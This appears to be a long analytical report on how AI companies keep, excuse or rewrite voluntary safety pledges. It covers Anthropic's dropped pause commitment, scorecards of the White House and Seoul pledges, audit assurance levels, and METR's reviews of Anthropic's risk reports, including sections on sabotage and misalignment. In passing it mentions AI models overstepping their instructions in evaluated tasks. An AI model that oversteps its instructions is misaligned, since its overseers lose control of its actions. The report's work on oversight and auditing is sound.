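Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to accept most of it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the pledge and actually pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third choice because they thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

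They still had serious objections. A pause, they argued, would have credibly signaled that the danger was real and could have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. Other companies had copied Anthropic's policy and might now copy the retreat without adding the reports. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models. If only governments can solve the problem, they added, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction with his November proposal for a law.

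Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite. Mowshowitz summarises his case as a general warning that companies make binding promises before they know enough, so they may choose the wrong ones and regret them. Karnofsky also fears that asking for too much can backfire when there is no political will to slow AI down. He says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause. If Anthropic published a similar list, outsiders could later compare it with what the company did.

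Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep its promises, but that it still broke them. People had relied on those promises. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, said the company and its staff had used the promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

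Habryka's conversations were private, but Hubinger's comment is in writing, and Thomas confirmed part of the rest. Thomas wrote that the text of the first version and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement". He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but disputed that it had made regulation less likely.

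Much of this disagreement comes from treating two promises as one. Anthropic promised in writing to pause under certain conditions for as long as the policy required it. As far as anyone has shown, it kept that promise, because it changed the policy before it declared that those conditions had arisen. Many listeners also heard a promise not to weaken the policy when it became inconvenient. Anthropic never wrote that down, and Hubinger has since said that his comments were about where the lines were, not whether they would move. But the employees who presented the policy as a restraint implied it, because a policy does little to restrain a company that can drop its limits whenever they start to bind.

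In April Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and he promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". He didn't say how long or how costly the pause would have to be, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's November pause on releases qualifies. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

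### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might relax its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

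The duty to announce makes this clause easier to check than most, because OpenAI would break its own rule if it used the clause in secret. The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is less reassuring. Suppose three companies have safeguards that rate 10, 10 and 4 on some scale. The first can drop to 5 and still be better than the third, and the second can then do the same. All three would then be close to the level of the least careful company, even though none had dropped below it.

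Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless other companies adopted similar ones. A year later Anthropic moved towards that position, though it retained more commitments that apply whatever its rivals do.

OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since the summer of 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the framework's highest danger level for hacking, "Critical". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring alone added about 20% to its computing costs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*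 argued that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this into rules.

It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the competitor clause. The clause doesn't fit easily with the framework, because a company that must prove a training run safe before continuing can't also accept weaker proof when a rival is careless. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary, reports that the company left the first threshold undefined and argued that a lab that holds back alone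 can lose ground. Anthropic used the same premise in February, and OpenAI used it to argue for rules that bind everyone.

### Breaking, excusing and rewriting

A company breaks a promise when it does what the current text forbids or fails to do what the text requires. Anthropic reported a few small cases in October 2024. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it responded partly by extending the interval to six months. A more serious case may have come to light in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that document, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and rated its chemical and biological safeguards less favourably as a result. Anthropic had promised to maintain those protections, so the gap may have been an unintentional breach.

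An exception allows a company to depart from its main promise. Anthropic apparently never invoked its exception before dropping the clause. Doing so would have required it to explain publicly which rival had crossed which threshold, and others could have disputed its account.

When a company revises a promise with notice, it leaves the old promise on record and tells people that it no longer applies. Anthropic did this in February, but the new version took effect the day it was announced, so the public had no time to respond first. Thomas wrote that staff could read something close to the new version for at least three months, and Mowshowitz learned that the board had approved it only "very recently".

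A company revises silently when it changes the text without announcing it, which makes such cases hard to find. Anthropic's version 2.1 shows how easily people can miss even a disclosed change. The company had earlier promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The log at the back of the new policy recorded that the company had "decided not to maintain" this promise. Its web page called the changes minor updates and mentioned the replacement commitment but not the dropped one.

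### Rules for changing the rules

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or publish a redline. It has published redlines for all four updates since version 3.0, but not for the biggest rewrite.

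A notice period of, say, 60 days would let critics object before a change took effect and see whether the company was about to release a model that benefited from it. A redline would show deleted text, which summaries tend to leave out. If the company had to give a reason for each change, readers could check that reason later. For example, if Anthropic removed a threshold because tests couldn't determine whether a model had crossed it, a better test would be grounds for bringing the threshold back.

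The hardest case is a change made while people still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, or they would never write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changes that respond to a pending event. A company could meet that bar by agreeing not to weaken a threshold while its own staff or an outside reviewer can't confidently rule out that a model has crossed it.

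The ban would have to leave companies free to tighten their rules. OpenAI began its rewrite just as Astra approached a threshold, and it would have been absurd to make it wait 60 days before adding monitoring. A complete freeze could also last for years, because the ambiguity may never be resolved. A company could instead be allowed to change the wording if it published its verdict on the disputed model under both the old and new text. Anthropic would then have had to state in February whether it could show that Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold it was deleting. In August, it would have had to state whether its July models would have crossed the research threshold as it stood in June.

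## How earlier voluntary pledges fared when outsiders scored them

The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 gave outsiders a stable text to grade, because no company could change them alone, whereas it can rewrite its own safety policy whenever its board agrees. Several groups have compiled scorecards. None of them measured the share of promises that companies kept, so an average score of 53% doesn't mean that companies kept about half. A company's score usually depends on what it published as well as on what it did, and sometimes only on what it published.

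### Thirty questions about the White House pledge

The most detailed scorecard of a joint pledge covers the commitments companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the pledge's own words. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three items: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

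Scoring the 16 companies took 480 judgements. A company got a point if the researchers found something it had published by 31 December 2024 showing that it had done what the item described. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

The average company got 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4 (13%). The results varied even more between commitments than the average suggests:

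| Commitment | Points, all companies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio so that people can recognise them | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find faults) | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35% |
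| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 11 of 48 | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for model weights, 17%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir's score. The item-by-item table gives Palantir all three points, for a total of 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. But the introduction lists Palantir among the companies with no points, which would make the total 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. Securing model weights scores lowest either way, and removing Palantir's three points would lower the overall average only from 53.3% to 52.7%.

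Two of the researchers scored every item separately before the team settled on final scores. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%. Slightly more than half of the final scores were points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree on about 241 items. The two researchers agreed on 122 more than that, out of a possible 239, which is about 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call this agreement "substantial", a word statisticians usually reserve for values above 0.6.

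The team discussed all 117 disagreements, so the final scores are more reliable than the first ones. But there were about seven disputed items per company, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft finished one point apart, so their order means very little. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large for such disagreements to explain.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the most advanced AI companies, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap is automatic, because membership was the main evidence for two of the items, on sharing information with other companies and on belonging to a group that shares information about risks. Without those two items, the gap narrows only from 34 percentage points to about 30.

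The study also found that early signatories did better: the July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. This nearly repeats the previous finding, because the July group consists of the Forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. Most of these companies are very large and have many people to write policies and reports, so it is hard to know whether they took the pledge more seriously or just documented more of what they did.

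### What a zero means, and what a point means

A zero means the researchers found no good public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so a company could get one without having broken it. Adobe had described internal red-teaming of its image generator, but it got a zero for this because it hadn't made clear which risks the tests covered. Amazon had said it attacked its own models to find faults, but it got a zero for reporting on those tests because it hadn't published the results. Amazon's zero is closer to a broken promise than Adobe's, since reporting results was specifically part of the pledge.

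Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could fulfill the other seven and still score zero on them if it didn't disclose what it had done.

Silence is stronger evidence on some items than on others. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to advertise the offer or nobody will claim the money, while one that watches its own staff for signs of theft has good reasons not to discuss it. Suppose that 95% of companies with a bounty mention it in public, but only 30% of those with an insider-threat programme do. If a reader starts by giving each a 50% chance of existing, silence lowers that chance to about 5% for the bounty but only to about 41% for the insider-threat programme. The poor result for bounties is therefore more worrying than it looks beside the even poorer one for model weights.

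Some of the zeros may concern models the pledge didn't cover. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a July signatory whose models stayed behind the leaders might have had very few duties. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored every company's main model, whether or not the pledge covered it, which makes the companies easier to compare.

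Points can also mislead. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full points for marking AI-made images and audio, many of them because they had no models that made either and so had nothing to mark. Amazon, for example, got the point for audio because its Nova models couldn't produce any. The eight companies that did make image or audio models still averaged 84%, so the good result isn't only due to how the points were awarded. But the easy points raise the overall average, which would be 47% without this commitment.

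The researchers also gave companies points for helpful steps but deducted none for conduct that worked against the same pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues reported this case and doubted whether a promise as broad as "protecting children" means much. They would have struggled to deduct points consistently, because nobody had defined how much protection was enough.

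Even a deserved point doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. Adobe got full marks for marking AI-made content, but it had helped found an industry group for that purpose in 2019, four years before it signed. To measure the pledge's effect, we would need to know what each company was already doing when it signed. Partly for this reason, the researchers wanted future pledges to require a report after six months. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but noted that such a page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

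Companies' own claims of success are a poor substitute for outside scoring. Meta said it had kept the commitment to share information by publicly releasing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, but hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

### The election accord, on the companies' own account

The next joint pledge, the AI Elections Accord of February 2024, concerned deceptive AI content in elections. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, examines how well 27 signatories followed through on the accord's eight commitments. It draws on replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates on the accord's website that September, and replies to the centre's own request in December.

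About 85% of companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half posted an update, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the answers covered about two thirds of the commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok did all three.

The centre accepted everything the companies told it as true, and its top rating was "commitment met per self-report". It could not check the claims because the accord gave outsiders no right to inspect anything and set no common measures of progress.

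The ratings mostly measure how well companies described their work. Google got "partially met" for public education based on a website update that said it supported media literacy. It got the full rating for the same commitment based on its letter to Warner, which mentioned €25 million in funding and information panels on several of its services. Google was presumably doing much the same work in both cases.

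According to the methodology in the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of "not met" ratings came from reports that companies never submitted. Adobe received eight of these ratings for not answering the December request. But the Center then combined the three sets of ratings by taking each company's best rating on each commitment, and its company-by-company table shows Adobe with four commitments met, three partly met and one not met. Counting all the individual ratings would make Adobe look much worse than the combined result does.

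The centre handled irrelevant promises better than the White House scorecard did. It marked them "not applicable", so companies didn't get credit for keeping promises they couldn't break. Arm, for example, designs computer processors and had no platform on which to police content.

Silence also matters more under this accord because one of its eight commitments was transparency to the public. A company that reported nothing about its work on the accord arguably broke that commitment, whatever it did about the other seven.

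The Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the companies kept their word, because deceptive content might have had little effect even if they had done nothing.

### Who published a safety framework

In the Seoul pledge of May 2024, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was much easier to check, because anyone could see whether the framework had been published by then.

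Sixteen companies made the promise in Seoul. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the deadline, which is why some counts use 16 companies and others 20. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers all 20:

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
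| Something related | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Neither | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the 20 companies kept the central promise, at least on paper, by about the time it came due. Most or all of the other eight were very late. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight companies without a framework that November, including all three Chinese signatories. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

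The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, was stricter. It graded the original 16 signatories and gave Anthropic the highest mark, a B-. Six companies got an F, and they were among ten that had not done everything the pledge required. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the same results as six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

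The Midas Project counted Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short, although both are on METR's list of published frameworks. Both findings can be true because METR recorded whether a document existed, and added that listing it was no endorsement. The pledge also asked for certain contents, including thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and a procedure for when a model reached one, which a company could leave out and still publish on time. Even including everything didn't guarantee a good grade, because the Midas Project found the thresholds vague in all the frameworks, even those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

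Seoul also provides the best evidence that a voluntary pledge can change what companies do. Only a few companies had detailed frameworks in the autumn of 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published in November 2025, found that at least 12 had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. Since METR's early list already had 12 names, most of the new frameworks must have appeared in the first months of the year, close to the deadline. The pledge may not have been the only reason, because the European Union was also preparing rules that would call for such documents, but so many companies are very unlikely to have finished at the same time by coincidence.

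### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing deadline

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card (a safety report much like a system card) with it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described this as going back on both the White House and the Seoul pledges.

Google published a card with only a short section on safety tests 22 days after the release. On 28 April it replaced this with a 17-page version that described particular evaluations and significant, though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas such as hacking. The longer card mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of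 ‘breach of trust’*). They objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say whether the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers.

The complaint about the delay is reasonable if the point of a safety report is to help people decide whether to rely on a model. Customers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than a month before they could read a detailed account of its dangers. But it is harder to show that Google broke its commitment. The White House text committed companies to "publicly report model or system capabilities", including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests, but set no deadline. Google could therefore claim to have kept its promise on 28 April, and could have claimed the same if it had published months later.

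The White House scorecard couldn't have settled the argument, because its evidence stopped at the end of 2024. Google then had six of the seven points for public reporting. If the researchers had checked again on 1 April 2025, they would have found no safety evaluations for Google's new main model, but on 1 May they would have found some. None of the 30 items included a deadline, so a company that published five weeks late could get the same point as one that published on time.

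If the pledge had required a report by the day of release, everyone could have agreed that Google broke it. A deadline would not have resolved the lawmakers' other complaint, because even the longer card didn't tell customers who had tested the model.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. For each of the 780 combinations of framework and criterion, they published a score, the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could check their work.

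Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would get if it copied the best answer that any of the 12 gave to each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
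| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

As the last column shows, a company could triple the median score using only practices that its competitors had already written into their own policies, so companies can't excuse low scores by calling the standard impossible. The gap is biggest in the first row, which covers practices that don't require a scientific breakthrough. The median score for giving one executive formal responsibility for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

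A fair objection to these scores is that companies have been writing such policies for only a few years, whereas airlines have had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues accepted that low scores might be natural in such a young field. The objection is strongest for measuring risks, the bottom row of the four parts, where even the best answers combined reach only 39%. No company scored more than 25% for defining how much risk it was willing to accept.

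The researchers graded what the documents commit companies to, so these percentages show almost nothing about whether companies keep their promises. A company that promises yearly audits and never holds one would still get credit for the promise. The grades are useful because they show how much there is to check. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. They concluded that this wording makes it difficult to tell afterwards whether a company has done what it said.

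Grading only one version of a framework also misses commitments removed from earlier versions. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of companies' frameworks to see which changes the companies disclosed. One entry concerns Anthropic's removal of a commitment to delete a model's weights. Anthropic had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a group, but it hadn't mentioned this one.

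### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The broadest recent scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling future AI. Staff collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

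| Company | Grade | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though it is listed as a C+ in one passage of the index. The scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by even less. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. With only seven graders, some of whom skipped some areas, gaps this small shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of a company.

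The index measures how responsible a company is, which is much broader than whether it kept its promises. DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F for safety frameworks, but only Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge to publish one. Another indicator records whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, though a company can decline to sign without breaking any commitment.

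The survey let this index ask companies about things they had no reason to raise themselves and that a search of public documents couldn't reveal. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been through "some period of broad internal use" before outsiders finished testing it. It also said it had no written rule requiring it to tell any outside body about serious incidents. Five of the nine companies replied. xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers may have contributed to the fall, but the experts also criticised xAI for gaps in its testing and for a chatbot that produced sexual images of minors.

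The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. It warns that outsiders often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. Doubling the number of indicators wouldn't solve either problem, because both come from judging a company from outside.

### Where the scorecards agree

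The records of the four companies that signed every joint pledge are the easiest to compare.

| Company | White House pledge, evidence to the end of 2024 | Answered all three requests about the election accord | Framework on METR's early 2025 list | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | No | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | No | Yes | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | C |

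Anthropic came first in three of the four gradings, those by the Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, and finished one point behind OpenAI in the other. Meta trailed the other three companies in both the White House scores and the index. The columns don't show that the companies got worse between 2024 and 2026, because an 80% for having published evidence and a C+ for overall responsibility are on different scales.

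The scorecards are also less independent of one another than they seem. Nearly all of them rely on the same public documents, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, along with much of the evidence, from SaferAI. If Anthropic is simply better than its rivals at writing policies, it will come first every time. The scorecards' agreement makes it quite likely that Anthropic discloses more than most companies, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic is safer. Checking that would require access to the company.

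The graders' findings about *which* promises companies keep are more informative, because the differences are so large. These are some of the items in the White House pledge:

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety standards | 16 |
| Report what people shouldn't use the model for | 15 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
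| Report the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped them sell something. Every company describes what its models can do, because customers want to know. All 16 got the point for joining a forum through the same body, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and joining doesn't require a company to reveal much. Fewer than a third published the results of their safety tests, which can embarrass a company. These reporting items all come from the one commitment that explicitly required publication, so secrecy is not much of an excuse for the difference.

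Wang and colleagues describe an earlier review that found a similar pattern. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. She found that companies had done more on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems.

Companies also seem more likely to act when a promise names a document and a date. Twelve of 20 companies published a safety framework by the Seoul pledge's deadline or shortly after, even though writing one is more work than joining a forum. But the hardest promise in the pledge concerned the framework's content. Companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

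The 2026 index gives two different impressions of how companies have kept that promise. Its entry for the Seoul pledge records that Anthropic and Meta have published frameworks and put most of them into practice, as the two companies reported in the survey. Elsewhere, the Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, and one of its experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both findings can be true, because a company can publish the document it promised and follow most of it, but rewrite the part that would have required it to stop.

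## Who can check a safety claim, and with what access

The people who compiled the scorecards worked from what companies had published or chose to tell them. An outsider who wants to know whether a company ran its tests honestly needs to see more than that, and the company usually decides how much more. There are roughly five levels of access:

| Access | Who has it | A claim it can settle | A claim it can't settle |
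|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public documents | Anyone | The company published its safety framework by the deadline | The company ran its tests as described |
| Testing the released model | Any customer | The product answers a particular dangerous question | An unreleased version was too dangerous to sell |
| Testing before release | Testers the company invites | The company fixed a fault that the testers had found | The company's own staff use the model safely |
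| Reading unredacted reports | Reviewers the company accepts | The public version of a report matches the private one | The private version includes every bad result |
| Working inside the company | Embedded evaluators | The test results arrived before the decision they supposedly caused | Rivals would have released something just as dangerous |

Customers couldn't test how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped because OpenAI withheld it, so checking the company's hazard claim would have required at least the access that pre-release testers get. Even that access doesn't cover how a company uses a model internally. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing isn't an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released to the public.

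An outsider is unlikely to learn much about motives without working inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can follow decisions about how staff build and deploy models, and who can speak directly to employees. An evaluator with this access at OpenAI in September could have seen whether anyone had dropped GPT-6.1 before the results came in, but could still have missed a decision that executives made privately and didn't record.

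People with more access usually have less freedom to talk about what they find. A customer who discovers a fault in a chatbot can post it online. An evaluator working inside the company may know far more, but may need the company's agreement to publish the evidence. The public benefits from a check only if the same person can see the evidence and report what it shows.

### What an auditor can conclude

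*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such checks. An auditor with secure access to non-public information would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

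Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, not only its models. A model might pass every test while the company stores its weights carelessly or ignores its safety staff, so model tests alone can't show that the company is safe.

The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the group recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. An auditor might write: "The model we received overstepped its instructions in 12 of 200 tasks. We are assuming it is the model the company plans to sell."

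AAL-2 is the group's near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At this level, auditors see more, depend less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company. They might write, "As far as the records and interviews show, the company applies its testing policy to the models its own staff use." At AAL-3 auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. But neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

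An audit in 2026 can catch mistakes, wishful thinking and careless wording, which are probably more common than elaborate fraud, but even a very good one can't rule out serious deception. A good result on an AAL-1 audit therefore gives someone who already suspects a company of fraud no reason to change their mind.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them stops being true. In November, METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier.

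To keep auditors independent, the group wants them to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People would have to wait before moving from the industry to an audit job or the reverse. The group also wants a body like the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron collapsed, which would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

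### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports have had more outside scrutiny than most safety documents. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report. Letting someone other than the managers request a review helps, because a company could otherwise skip it when it had the most to hide. METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments predate this rule. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.

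METR's review of the February 2026 report shows that a careful reader can catch flaws in the evidence for a safety claim. Anthropic surveyed staff about whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk.

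METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The result is hard to summarise in a headline because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate.

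METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on very different terms. Its review of the part about misaligned models, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

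A company's veto over outside reviews is a problem even if the company never uses it, because readers who don't know how many reviews it has blocked can't tell how much the published ones prove. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees six favourable reviews and one critical one, and all seven may be entirely honest.

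METR had much more access for the part about automated research. It read a private version of the report and could compare it with the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up in research from AI, but one still below a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

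METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it's hard to call it false. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly a factor of 2, and readers couldn't tell how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

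### Evaluators who work inside the company

METR had this access because some of its staff were working at Anthropic. In his September essay, Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. They would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

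Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that METR had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the fullest account of the terms. Сизов reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

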